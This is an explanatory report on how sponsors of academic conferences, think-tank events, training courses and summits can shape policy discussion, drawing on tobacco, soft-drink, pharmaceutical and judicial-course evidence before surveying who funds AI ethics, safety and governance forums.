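# How sponsors of academic and think-tank events influence AI governance, and how to keep such events independent

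## What a sponsored policy event is and how money can shape it

Before the 2014 International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health in Rio de Janeiro, its chairman emailed a researcher about a phone call with a vice-president of Coca-Cola, one of the event's sponsors. The chairman and the vice-president had decided to hold a 90-minute session on a childhood obesity study that Coca-Cola was funding, "as part of our sponsorship agreement". *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* (Wood, Ruskin and Sacks, 2020) published the exchange, which came to light through public records requests to American universities.

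Researchers and public health officials both attended that congress, which makes it a policy convening, a meeting where experts and people who make or influence public policy discuss a policy question. Companies, foundations and governments pay for many such meetings on how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). A sponsor is anyone who provides money, travel, staff or premises for a convening. An interested sponsor is one that stands to gain or lose from the policies under discussion. A frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, is an interested sponsor of any workshop on AI rules. So is a foundation whose endowment holds shares in such a company.

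An event is independent if its topics, speakers, guests and conclusions are what they would have been had the money come from someone with no stake. Nobody can observe this directly, because the comparison is with an event that never took place. A meeting can endorse exactly what its sponsor wants and still be independent, if the same people would have said the same things with neutral funding, and it can lack independence even while criticising its sponsor, if the criticism would otherwise have been sharper.

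### Kinds of event

An open academic conference admits anyone who pays the registration fee. A programme committee, which decides the event's topics and speakers, chooses most of the talks from papers that researchers submit. Sponsors help to pay for the large venue such a conference needs. Coca-Cola gave 100,000 Australian dollars towards the 2012 physical activity congress in Sydney and 249,467 US dollars towards the one in Rio. Wood and colleagues, who want such sponsorship to end, accept that the organisers would have had to find those sums elsewhere. In computer science, the parent discipline of AI, Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, found corporate sponsors at 168 of 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, and more than 100 of them at a single computer vision conference in 2017.

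An invitation-only dialogue costs far less. It requires a room, travel for a few dozen people, a chairperson and someone to write up the discussion, and most of its value comes from who is invited.

A think tank can hold a panel or a one-day conference using its existing staff and premises, so a general grant made years earlier may fund the event. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chair of Google's parent company, had given $21 million over the years to New America, a Washington think tank, according to The Intercept (2017).

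Training courses for officials need teachers, time and usually hospitality. From 1976 to 1998 the Manne Economics Institute, funded partly by business foundations and corporations, taught two-week economics courses to American federal judges. The organisers paid all expenses at a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. By 1990 forty percent of federal judges had attended (Ash, Chen and Naidu, *Ideas Have Consequences*, 2026).

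The host government normally pays the main costs of an intergovernmental summit, such as the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. These include security, interpretation and months of diplomacy over a joint text. Companies tend to participate in the summit or sponsor side events.

### Five things a sponsor can affect

**The questions.** Rhona Applebaum, the Coca-Cola vice-president in the Rio exchange, wrote to researchers the company funded that the key to the topics for 2014 "continues to be individual behaviour and motivation". That framing directs attention to exercise and personal choice and away from soft drinks. In AI the evidence is thinner. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined workshops on ethics or fairness held from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. All but one had an organiser with a current or recent affiliation to a big technology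 company. The exception, on AI in financial services, featured four heads of AI from large banks. This count does not show which questions other organisers would have chosen.

A sponsor can also influence which questions get discussed, without changing any event's agenda, by funding only events on subjects it likes. Each of those events might pass the independence test, but the overall mix of events would still favor those subjects.

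**The speakers.** A programme can be unbalanced even when its list of speakers is balanced. The Manne courses had liberal as well as conservative economists on the faculty, but George Priest, who taught there regularly, said the organiser confined the liberals to subjects far from their own: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". Henry Butler, a former director, recalled instead that Paul Samuelson, the most eminent of the liberals, lectured on whatever he wanted, usually personal investment. Either way, the judges heard little from Samuelson about regulation. Google-funded conferences at George Mason University, discussed further under the choice of speakers, raise the same problem in technology policy.

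**Sponsors can influence who attends.** In the 1990s British American Tobacco wanted European Union law to require a form of risk assessment that its managers believed would prevent restrictions on smoking in public. The company knew that a campaign with visible tobacco links would probably fail, so it approached the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank close to the European Commission. Together they recruited oil, chemical and pharmaceutical companies to the Risk Forum, an invitation-only group inside the centre. Katherine Smith, Anna Gilmore and Gary Fooks describe this in a panel within Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. Companies can also pay for access to officials, as when drug companies paid to join American regulators at meetings on painkiller trials.

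A meeting often produces a report, a statement or a volume of papers, which readers who were not there may take for the view of the field. Bero counted 11 symposia on passive smoking whose proceedings appeared between 1965 and 1993. Tobacco companies or their affiliates sponsored six of them, and two of those six volumes did not acknowledge the sponsorship. None of the 11 volumes was peer reviewed, but industry representatives and sympathetic writers later cited the papers as if they had been peer reviewed, or as the consensus of leading experts.

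**The sponsor's standing.** Wood and colleagues argue that a scientific conference lends legitimacy to a company and its views, especially when a respected official delivers the message. Respondents quoted in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a study of a conference on fairness and accountability in algorithmic systems, had a similar worry. One thought industry could adopt parts of the field's work in ways that barely help the people algorithms affect, while giving the systems "a false sense of legitimacy". A sponsor can gain legitimacy without interfering with the programme, so even a fully independent event can provide it.

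### Requests and anticipation

The email about the Rio session records direct influence, since the organiser discussed the programme with a sponsor and acted on what they discussed. Influence can also be anticipatory, when an organiser works out what will keep the money coming and plans accordingly, without discussing it with the sponsor.

The think tank New America offers an example from technology policy. In June 2016 its Open Markets programme, directed by Barry Lynn, held a conference on monopoly with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and asked Lynn why neither colleagues nor Google had known about the event in advance. When Lynn defended himself, she replied, "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others". Lynn wrote in his own email that Warren had planned to give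 the speech at New America's annual conference the month before. Although he was a critic of monopolies himself, he had advised against it because it might cause discomfort at high levels. The Intercept's account of the emails mentions no request from Google about the speech.

New America parted with Lynn and the programme a year later, after the programme had applauded a European fine on Google. Lynn attributed the break to Google's reaction, which Slaughter denied. When it released Slaughter's side of the correspondence, New America (2017) described the issue as one of "institutional norms of transparency and collegiality". The emails don't establish why Lynn lost his post. They are better evidence that concern about a funder had become part of planning events, since both sides wrote about it at the time.

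A firewall, meaning rules that keep a sponsor out of decisions about topics, speakers, guests or publications, blocks the sponsor's requests, but it doesn't stop an organiser who hopes for renewed funding from guessing what the sponsor wants. Such guesses also leave little evidence, because an organiser who never proposes a speaker the sponsor might dislike has no reason to write an email about it. The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, raises the same concern about special-interest money in think tanks, which it calls self-censorship and "perspective filtering".

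### What sponsorship is not

When lobbyists put a client's case to officials, the officials know whose case it is. At a sponsored event, the invitation comes from a university or think tank, and guests may hear the sponsor's preferred argument from someone with no visible connection to the sponsor. Sponsors may also lobby, and the Risk Forum shows how bringing people together can become a way to lobby.

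Sponsoring an event pays for deciding which findings and opinions are heard and who hears them, whereas funding research pays for producing findings. Much more has been written about research funding. *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology* cites one review that found 36 studies of how industry money affects medical research agendas, seven of them based on companies' internal records. Those results apply to events only by analogy, although one budget often covers both practices. Coca-Cola, for example, funded the childhood obesity study and then helped to get it a session.

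A company counts as a sponsor under the definition above if it lends an employee's working time to run the event, but not if the employee only presents a paper or sits in the audience. This distinction matters in AI because many of the leading researchers work for companies. One respondent in the FAccT study wanted limits on corporate researchers in the organising committee, as well as stricter disclosure of funding.

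### Three kinds of evidence

Internal documents are the best evidence of what a sponsor wanted and asked for. They become public when litigation forces a company to release them or when someone files a records request with a public body. In a 2012 memo of talking points, Coca-Cola claimed "no involvement in the deliberations about the agenda", and private emails were needed to show otherwise. Records requests can yield little. Wood and colleagues drew five email exchanges from the 36,931 pages that four requests produced. Gunnarsson, Ruskin and colleagues (2023), in *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers*, had better results, with 22 requests producing 11,488 pages relating to 239 events. Such requests work on public universities and agencies, but a private think tank can generally ignore them.

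Documents also need careful reading. *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, a study of British American Tobacco's files, warns that emails and strategy papers can be read in several ways and may reflect ambition or office politics, though it still rates them above interviews, in which managers tend to justify themselves. Companies also withhold some files as legally privileged. The files that are available can show what companies planned without showing whether it worked. In *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the … Institute of Medicine Report*, Tan, Kyriss and Glantz show close coordination among companies presenting to an expert committee, but acknowledge that the written record alone cannot establish that the presentations changed the outcome.

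Content analysis means coding a set of programmes or papers and counting. It needs no secret files, so a researcher can apply it to any event with a public programme. One recent example, *Transparency and conflicts of interest disclosure at an international periodontology conference*, found that the dental industry sponsored 30 of 74 main lectures, while only 6 of 163 invited presenters disclosed a possible financial conflict. Bero and colleagues compared 297 articles from the passive-smoking symposia with 100 journal articles on the same subject:

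| | Symposium articles | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the industry that tobacco is not harmful | 46% | 20% |
| Disclosed their source of funding | 22% | 60% |
| Had authors with tobacco industry affiliations | 35% | 6% |

These gaps are large, but they do not isolate the effect of sponsorship. Five of the 11 symposia had no known tobacco sponsor, so the comparison is between symposia and journals. Even with a direct comparison of sponsored and unsponsored symposia, the money may have changed what people said, or the sponsor may have found people who already held those views. The difference hardly matters to readers of the proceedings, but it matters to organisers choosing safeguards, because the second explanation would make it important who picks the speakers.

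Before-and-after studies follow the people who attended. Ash and colleagues matched attendance records from the Manne courses with published appeal rulings and a million criminal sentences. They compared how each judge decided before and after the course with how other judges on the same court were deciding in the same year. This comparison is stronger than most because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. The courses were also oversubscribed and took applicants in order of application, so neither the organisers nor a judge's passing enthusiasm had much influence on when each judge attended. Ash and colleagues still cannot completely rule out that judges timed their attendance, and some of the effect may come from advanced courses that attendees took later.

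Such a study can show that an event changed what its audience did, but not whether the sponsor changed the event. The same two weeks of economics might have influenced the judges just as much if a donor with no interest in regulation had paid for them.

### Why tobacco dominates, and what that does to the record

*Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* (Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues, 2014) found 361 health studies, published up to April 2011, that drew on companies' internal documents. Of these, 325 used tobacco files, and 97 percent of all 361 relied on documents from litigation. American states sued the cigarette companies in the 1990s, and the settlements, including the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, required the companies to open their files. The Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco, has kept them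 online since 2002, and its tobacco archive now holds more than 14 million items. The US National Cancer Institute also spent about $23 million on tobacco document research between 2000 and 2007, whereas most of the 20 studies of drug company documents reported no funding or did not mention any.

So tobacco is prominent at least as much because of lawsuits, an archive and a research budget as because of unusual conduct. The library has since added opioid, drug, chemical, food and fossil fuel companies, but not technology companies.

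Known cases are a poor guide to how often sponsors interfere. They came to light because somebody sued, a public university had to answer a records request, or colleagues fell out and released their emails. Events where something had gone wrong are more likely to be exposed in these ways, which would make interference look more common than it is. Missing evidence has the opposite effect. Tobacco companies destroyed documents, so *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* treats its own findings as conservative, and the released files do not cover companies that nobody sued. Over a third of the top American foreign policy think tanks disclose nothing about their donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America*. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Estimating how often sponsors interfere would require drawing events at random from a list such as Wang's and reading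 the correspondence behind each one. Wang describes existing work on conference sponsorship as mostly medical, and either qualitative or about particular sponsors.

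## How far a sponsored event can change what its audience does

Safeguards take an organiser time and sometimes money, which is worthwhile only if events change what guests do afterwards. Most events leave nothing to measure, but courts publish judges' rulings and hospital pharmacies count the drugs they hand out, so most of the evidence comes from judges and doctors. The fullest study, by Ash and colleagues, covers the Manne courses for American federal judges.

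### Who paid for the Manne courses, and who got in

The courses taught law and economics, a school of thought that assesses legal rules by their costs, their benefits and the incentives they create. In the 1970s its leading scholars were sceptical of labour law, environmental regulation and aggressive enforcement of antitrust law, the law against monopolies. Donors included Exxon, Ford, General Motors, Pfizer and Procter & Gamble. In 1980 a Washington Post reporter counted 105 corporate contributors and noted that at almost any time some federal judge was hearing a case involving them. Henry Manne, who organised the programme, recalled writing to eleven major corporations to ask for $10,000 each. "I related it heavily to antitrust," he said of the letters. All eleven paid, ten of them within a few weeks.

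The donors did not choose the judges. Butler, the former director, wrote that Manne admitted them in order of application, partly because he worried about being accused of recruiting judges whom particular contributors wanted to reach. The rule later helped researchers too, because from 1977 into the late 1980s late applicants had to wait for another session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

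### How the comparison worked

Ash and colleagues compared judges before and after they attended a course, using as a comparison group colleagues on the same court who had attended earlier or would attend later. They left out judges who never attended, because those judges differed from the others before any course took place.

For the appeal courts, they first measured how close the language of each opinion was to a list of terms typical of law and economics, such as "externality" and "transaction costs". They used word embeddings, which represent words as points in space and place words with similar uses close together, because most opinions contain hardly any of the listed terms and counting them would have produced mainly zeros. They also recorded whether a judge voted against the labour agencies, such as the National Labor Relations Board, or against the Environmental Protection Agency.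 As a broader check, they used an existing database in which researchers had labelled one appeal in twenty as liberal or conservative. For the trial courts, where the data begin in 1992, they recorded whether a convicted defendant went to prison.

The table gives the estimated change after attendance, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. "First years" means the first six years after the course for appeal judges and roughly the first five for trial judges.

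| Outcome | First years | All years in the data | First years, every case counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics language (standard deviations) | 0.36 (0.13) | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.10 (0.09) |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies (percentage points) | 15.7 (6.7) | 17.2 (4.8) | −0.8 (2.5) |
| Conservative votes in labour and regulation cases (percentage points) | 30.4 (13.0) | 5.1 (7.0) | 22.5 (11.7) |
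| Prison after conviction (percentage points) | 6.1 (2.8) | 4.9 (2.0) | 6.6 (1.8) |

The first column shows that judges who took the course wrote more like economists, ruled against regulators more often and sent more people to prison. Their conservative voting hardly changed outside labour and regulation, as one would expect if the course taught economics and did not simply make judges more right-wing. The prison result is surprising because the curriculum gave little attention to criminal law. Some judges seem to have applied the reasoning about deterrence to sentencing on their own. If so, an event can change what its audience does on questions that its sponsors were not paying to influence.

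The evidence is poor on antitrust, the subject of Manne's letters to the corporations. The abstract of the 2022 working paper by Ash and colleagues listed laxer antitrust enforcement among the effects of the course, but the abstract of the published article does not. In the later analysis, the estimate for the first years is 1.3 percentage points with a standard error of 15.4, which is too imprecise to show whether the course had an effect. The estimate for all years is positive but uncertain. The donors may have got what they wanted, but there are too few antitrust cases to tell.

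### How much weight the judges' results will bear

The most serious difficulty is in the last column of the table. In their main analysis, Ash and colleagues weighted the data so that each judge counted equally in each year, however many cases the judge heard. When they counted every case equally instead, the effect on votes against agencies disappeared. They suggest this is because the effect was larger in the early years, when courts heard fewer cases. That is plausible, but it also means that the main estimate depends heavily on judges with few relevant cases. When they capped the largest weights, the estimate fell to 11.5 points and was only marginally significant.

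Judges were already drifting towards voting against the agencies in the three years before they attended the course, so part of the apparent effect may come from judges who were changing their minds anyway and signed up for that reason. The drift disappears under several reasonable changes to the analysis, while the jump after attendance remains. Ash, Chen and Naidu concede that they cannot rule out this self-selection.

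There is another reason to be cautious about the size of this estimate. The paper's appendix puts the average of the agency-vote measure across all judges at 0.87. If that means judges voted against the agencies 87 percent of the time, there was little room for a rise of 16 points, which would have taken a judge from 84 percent to 100.

The language effect fades to almost nothing over the full period. Judges may have forgotten the economics, but it is equally possible that everyone else learned it, since law schools were teaching the subject by then and the comparison judges eventually took the course themselves. The method cannot distinguish these explanations because it compares early with late attenders. When the comparison includes judges who never attended, the language effect disappears, but the effects on agency votes and prison sentences remain, at 10.4 and 4.4 points.

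The prison result is the most robust, with a positive estimate in all 24 versions of the analysis, but the estimates range from 1.9 to 8.8 points. The result also fails a stricter test that allows for the possibility that attending judges were already following a curved trend of their own. Overall, the courses probably moved judges in a conservative direction on economic regulation and sentencing, but the size of the shift is much less certain.

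### The persuasion rate

To compare the course with other attempts to change minds, Ash and colleagues calculated a persuasion rate. This is the share of people who would not otherwise have acted in a certain way and did so because of a message. Dividing by that group matters, because nobody can persuade people who already agree. The formula is

p = 100 × (Δy / Δe) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

where Δy is the change in behaviour, Δe is the change in the share of people who received the message, and y₀ is the share who already behaved that way. Before the course, judges voted conservatively in 46 percent of economic cases, so y₀ is 0.46. Everyone who attended received the message, so Δe is 1. For Δy they took 0.05, their smallest estimate. Dividing 0.05 by 0.54 gives about 9 percent. Put in round numbers, of every 100 votes 46 would have been conservative anyway, and the course changed about 5 of the remaining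 54.

The paper compares this with two figures from other research, 11.6 percent for the effect of the Fox News channel on Republican voting and 19.5 percent for the effect of a ten-week subscription to The Washington Post on Democratic voting. By this measure, the two-week event had about as much effect as Fox News.

The 9 percent persuasion rate is much less certain than it looks. It is calculated from the 0.05 estimate in the "all years" column, which has a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with no persuasion and also with a rate of about 35 percent. The same calculation with the estimate for the first years gives 56 percent. The claim that the programme could account for a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism since the mid-1970s also relies on the 0.05 estimate.

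### What happened when drug companies paid for the trip

Companies have funded medical courses for decades, and the standard example of their influence is a small study of one hospital, *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (Orlowski and Wateska, 1992). The hospital's doctors accepted all-expenses-paid trips to resorts for symposia on two intravenous drugs, and the study compared pharmacy records from the 22 months before each symposium and the 17 months after. Average use of the first drug, an antibiotic, rose from 81 units to 272, and use of the second, a heart drug, rose from 34 to 87. Large hospitals across the country showed no such pattern. Most of the doctors who went had said that such a trip would not affect their prescribing.

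The study covers one hospital and about twenty travellers. The records count drug use across the whole hospital, so they don't show that the doctors who went to the resort wrote the extra prescriptions. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) rated the study at high risk of bias from confounding, meaning that other causes could have produced the change. The companies were also advertising and sending salespeople. The hospital had approved the heart drug only about 20 months before the symposium on it, so use of the drug may have been rising anyway.

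Brax and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of contact between practising doctors and drug companies, and a few others concern courses:

- Bowman (1988) surveyed doctors before and after a course that a single company had heavily subsidised. The share who most often chose that company's drug, diltiazem, for new patients rose from 22.3 to 33.9 percent. The doctors reported their own prescribing, and only 121 of 197 returned both forms.
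- Chren (1994) compared doctors in Cleveland who had asked their hospital to stock new drugs with doctors who had not. Among those who had taken a company's money to attend symposia, the odds of having requested that company's drug were 7.9 times as high. The margin of error runs from 1.1 to 55.6.
- Lieb (2014) found that German doctors who never went to sponsored courses prescribed a higher proportion of cheap generic drugs, 83 percent against 76. Only 11.5 percent of those invited answered, and the analysis did not adjust for other differences between the groups.
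- Yeh (2016) matched payment records with prescriptions in Massachusetts. Payments for educational training went with 4.8 percent more prescribing of brand-name cholesterol drugs. Other types of payment, including meals, showed no link.

Brax and colleagues pooled six of the 19 studies and found that contact with a company multiplied the odds of prescribing in its favour by about 2.5. Only two of the six involved courses, and the rest concerned sales visits, free samples and meals. Brax and colleagues rated the overall evidence as moderate quality, and dropping the studies at high risk of bias barely changed the result.

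*Uncertain Diagnosis*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that doctors who attend company presentations may already want to change what they prescribe. This is a fair objection, and most of the medical studies can't rule it out, because nothing like the Manne waiting list determined when each doctor attended. *Uncertain Diagnosis* also argues that researchers have looked mostly at situations where promotion could only do harm. None of the 19 studies measured what happened to patients.

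### Sponsor, content or hospitality

A sponsored course combines a funder, teaching and hospitality, and none of the studies so far separates their effects. Hospitality is the easiest part for an organiser to cut, but the medical evidence is mixed on how much it influences doctors. One American study of nearly 280,000 doctors, in the review by Brax and colleagues, found that a single sponsored meal was associated with higher prescribing of the promoted drug, with odds ratios between 1.2 and 2.2 depending on the drug. A survey of 83 doctors, *Influence of Medical Representatives on Prescribing Practices in Mekelle, Northern Ethiopia*, found a strong link between gifts and influenced prescribing, while the link with sponsored training was not significant after adjusting for other factors. Yeh's payment records, by contrast, suggest an influence from training rather than meals. Another review,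 *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, found no significant link between company lunches or dinners and requests for a hospital to stock the company's drug.

Experiments with legislators show the effect of content more clearly. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer worked for a veterans' caucus in an American state legislature and briefed legislators one to one on randomly chosen bills, with no resort or company involved. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators. Legislators were 60 percent more likely to sponsor a bill if they had been briefed on it. One briefing was critical because the bill had a drafting flaw, and support for that bill fell. Support moved in the direction of the briefing's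 content, though mostly among legislators already inclined to agree.

Content alone can therefore influence officials, so a sponsor that shapes the content doesn't need an attractive location. The messenger also matters. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan staff member influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. This is probably the best clue to what a sponsor gains when a university or think tank hosts an event. The same argument may persuade more when it comes from someone who appears to have no client. That is an inference, since the experiments did not test a neutral host repeating a sponsor's message.

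Some of the Manne effect may also have come from social contact rather than the lectures. The organisers mailed judges material and invited them to later workshops. Ash and colleagues found that Republican-appointed judges who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. Judges used no more statistical language after the course, and perhaps less, so they learned a way of framing cases more than a set of analytical tools.

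### Whether teaching sound economics is undue influence

The Manne courses taught only mainstream economics. Judges of both parties, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, praised them. Robert Carter, a trial judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy" but said he had learned to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. On this account, the judges' rulings changed because they became better informed. Baye and Wright, whom Ash and colleagues cite, found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economic training.

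The case against such a course is that it can mislead by what it leaves out, even if everything it teaches is defensible. In 1979 Fortune magazine quoted a Manne instructor who said he would refuse a magic capsule to clean the air of Los Angeles, because cleaner air would raise rents for the poor. Rents do tend to rise where air improves. But an economist could as correctly have taught the judges how to value the illness that dirty air causes, and a judge hearing a case about the Environmental Protection Agency would want both lessons. Ash, Chen and Naidu suggest that rigour may even strengthen the effect. Skilled professionals would see through crude advocacy, but an expert whose discipline obliges him to report what the analysis shows can reasonably persuade them, even when they know which way he leans. Bias can then enter through his choice of which analysis to run.

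Teaching is meant to change minds, so influence alone is not a reason to object to a sponsored course. A better test is whether a funder with no stake would have paid for the same curriculum. For the Manne courses, the fundraising letters suggest that this is doubtful, and some donors had cases before the judges they were helping to teach. That is enough to call the influence undue, even if every lecture was correct. Someone who thinks the law of the 1970s badly needed more economics could reply that the judges ended up closer to the truth, whoever paid. But the donors could not have known that in advance, and nothing in the arrangement would have stopped them if they had been wrong.

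### What carries over to officials working on AI

No published study appears to have followed officials from an AI policy course or dialogue to their later decisions. In the closest experiment, described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error, expert information, or only background on the think tank. Each email also invited the legislator to a webinar. Compared with the background message, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending the webinar, so these results don't show whether the emails changed how legislators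 voted.

Schiff and Schiff (2024) also report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that legislators responded equally to emails about economic competition and emails about ethics. This suggests that a sponsor can choose the framing it prefers without losing its audience. They also found that legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more.

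Courses that teach officials to use AI could make them friendlier towards a particular supplier or more relaxed about regulation. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes one such course, at the government school of Brazil's Federal District, but the paper measures productivity and would not detect those changes.

The Manne effect on language was about twice as large, 0.78 standard deviations, on courts where few colleagues had attended, and the effect on votes against agencies was nearly twice as large there too. This older evidence is relevant because economics was new to those judges, as AI is to many of the officials who now have to regulate it. There is also some evidence from regulators. Ash and colleagues cite research by Azgad-Tromer and Talley, who found that utility regulators set prices closer to standard finance theory after a training programme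 in finance.

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI governance. Federal judges have life tenure and cast their own votes, and doctors can act on a symposium the next morning by writing a prescription. An official drafting AI rules, by contrast, answers to superiors and hears from lawyers and lobbyists on several sides, any of whom may undo a course's influence. The Manne course also lasted two weeks, sometimes with classes into the evening, so its results are weak evidence of what a panel discussion or a single dinner would do. The closest match in AI would be a residential course of several days for officials from a new regulator, particularly if its organisers kept in touch with them afterwards.

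Guests also talk to their colleagues. LSE's *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019) describes research in which legislators received reports on bills. It estimates that for every ten legislators convinced by a report, eight others who shared an office suite with them were persuaded too. An event for thirty officials may therefore reach many people who never saw the programme or learned who paid for it.

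## Who pays for AI safety and governance forums

Technology companies openly sponsor the academic conferences on AI ethics. Foundations pay for closed dialogues among scientists and for a well-known course for congressional staff. Governments host the big summits, and AI companies hold their own events. Nearly all of these sponsors, including the foundations, have some stake in the policies under discussion. The sums are small by the industry's standards, and some organisers name their funders without saying how much they gave.

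### Academic conferences

FAccT, the fairness conference where some participants worried about lending legitimacy to industry, met in Athens in June 2025. Its organisers expected more than 500 researchers, technologists, policymakers and campaigners. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society behind the conference, thanked nine funders in *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025): Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, Sony, TikTok and a research centre called Trustworthy Data Science & Security. ACM gave no amounts, but FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* lists five levels, from $10,000 to $75,000. If each of the nine bought one of these packages, they paid between $90,000 and $675,000 altogether. Attendees can find out the actual total at the conference's town hall meeting, where the general chairs present a budget.

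FAccT's sponsors get their logo on the website, thanks from the stage and free registrations. Those giving $30,000 or more also get contact details for attendees who have agreed to share them. Sponsors have no say over papers, speakers, committees or prizes, and no company can pay for a particular session because the money goes into a general fund. FAccT's committees can also turn a sponsor away. When FAccT (2023) reviewed other computing conferences, it found sponsorship policies at three, including NeurIPS, and none at four others.

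FAccT's sponsorship policy keeps sponsors' money away from the programme, but it doesn't cover sponsors' employees who help to run the conference. The organisers for 2026 include staff of Google, Microsoft, Meta and eBay. One of the five chairs of CRAFT, a track of sessions selected separately from the papers, works for Meta, which helped to pay for the 2025 conference. As a sponsor, Meta can have no say in which CRAFT sessions the conference accepts. Researchers usually take on such work as individuals, and a Meta employee may be harder on Meta than an outsider would be. Still, if Meta gives its employee working time for the job, it is sponsoring the conference in a second way that the policy doesn't cover.

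The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which ACM runs jointly with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is less strict. For its October 2026 meeting in Malmö, AIES (2026) listed Google as a gold sponsor and IBM as a silver one. AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* prices gold at $20,000 and silver at $10,000, so at those rates the two companies paid $30,000 in total. A sponsor may also be able to pay for a reception, a student lunch or a best paper award, which is earmarked support of the kind FAccT refuses. A company selling AI could therefore fund the prize for the best paper on AI ethics. The AIES website lists policies on authorship, peer review and conduct but none on sponsorship, so the gap FAccT's reviewers noticed in 2023 seems to remain.

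The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is newer and relies on grants. It held its first conference at the OECD's Paris headquarters in February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, the event was free and invitation-only, and people had to send a statement of interest or propose a talk to be invited. Free admission helps campaigners and academics with small budgets, but it leaves the organisers with no registration fees to fall back on if a funder withdraws.

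In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published details of a $1.95 million grant to the association for general support (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026). The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The grant isn't for any particular session, but the institute has firm views on the questions that IASEAI's conferences discuss. The institute published the grant well after the first conference, so it isn't evidence of who paid for that conference.

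### Closed dialogues and courses for officials

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from around the world to work on reducing risks from AI. The non-profit that runs them, the Safe AI Forum, began as a project inside FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research and organises events, and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Until then FAR.AI was its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor normally receives and manages a smaller project's money, which makes it an intermediary, an organisation through which a sponsor's money reaches an event. Someone searching a grant database for the dialogues might therefore have found only FAR.AI's name.

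The Packard Foundation, which a founder of Hewlett-Packard set up, lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues on its page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gave $1,167,513 towards the forum's operating expenses, according to Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*, which reproduces the funder's records. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

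Coefficient also recommended $6.65 million over two years (according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*) for FAR.AI's programme of events and outreach, which aims to build and coordinate the fields of AI safety research and governance. The grant is about ten times the most that FAccT's nine funders together could have paid at list prices, although it covers two years and activities other than events.

The best-known course for American legislative staff is the *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Staff from both chambers, who draft bills and brief members of Congress, spend three days on campus with Stanford academics, Silicon Valley leaders and people from civil society organisations (Stanford HAI, 2026). LegiStorm (2024), which tracks congressional staff, used travel disclosures to count 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024.

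Best of AI, a news-summary site, reported that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation was the main funder of an earlier session of Stanford HAI's congressional boot camp. Russell Wald, then HAI's director of policy, said that his division took no corporate money. His statement did not cover the rest of the institute and is now a few years old. By the time of the August session's booklet, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wald was executive director of the whole institute.

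Speakers from Google, Meta and Anthropic still took part in that earlier session, so they could present their companies' views on AI policy to congressional staff without the companies paying for the event. Refusing corporate money removes one source of influence, but organisers who invite companies to speak still have to decide how much of the programme to give them.

### Summits and what governments want from them

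Government sponsorship is not necessarily neutral, because governments have industries to promote and have used the AI summits to do it. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul and Paris. The Indian government hosted it alongside an expo, for which its Press Information Bureau expected more than 400 exhibitors and 150,000 visitors. Fortune (2026) reported that the summit closed with a joint declaration and a $200 billion boost in investment. Similarly, on the eve of the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France.

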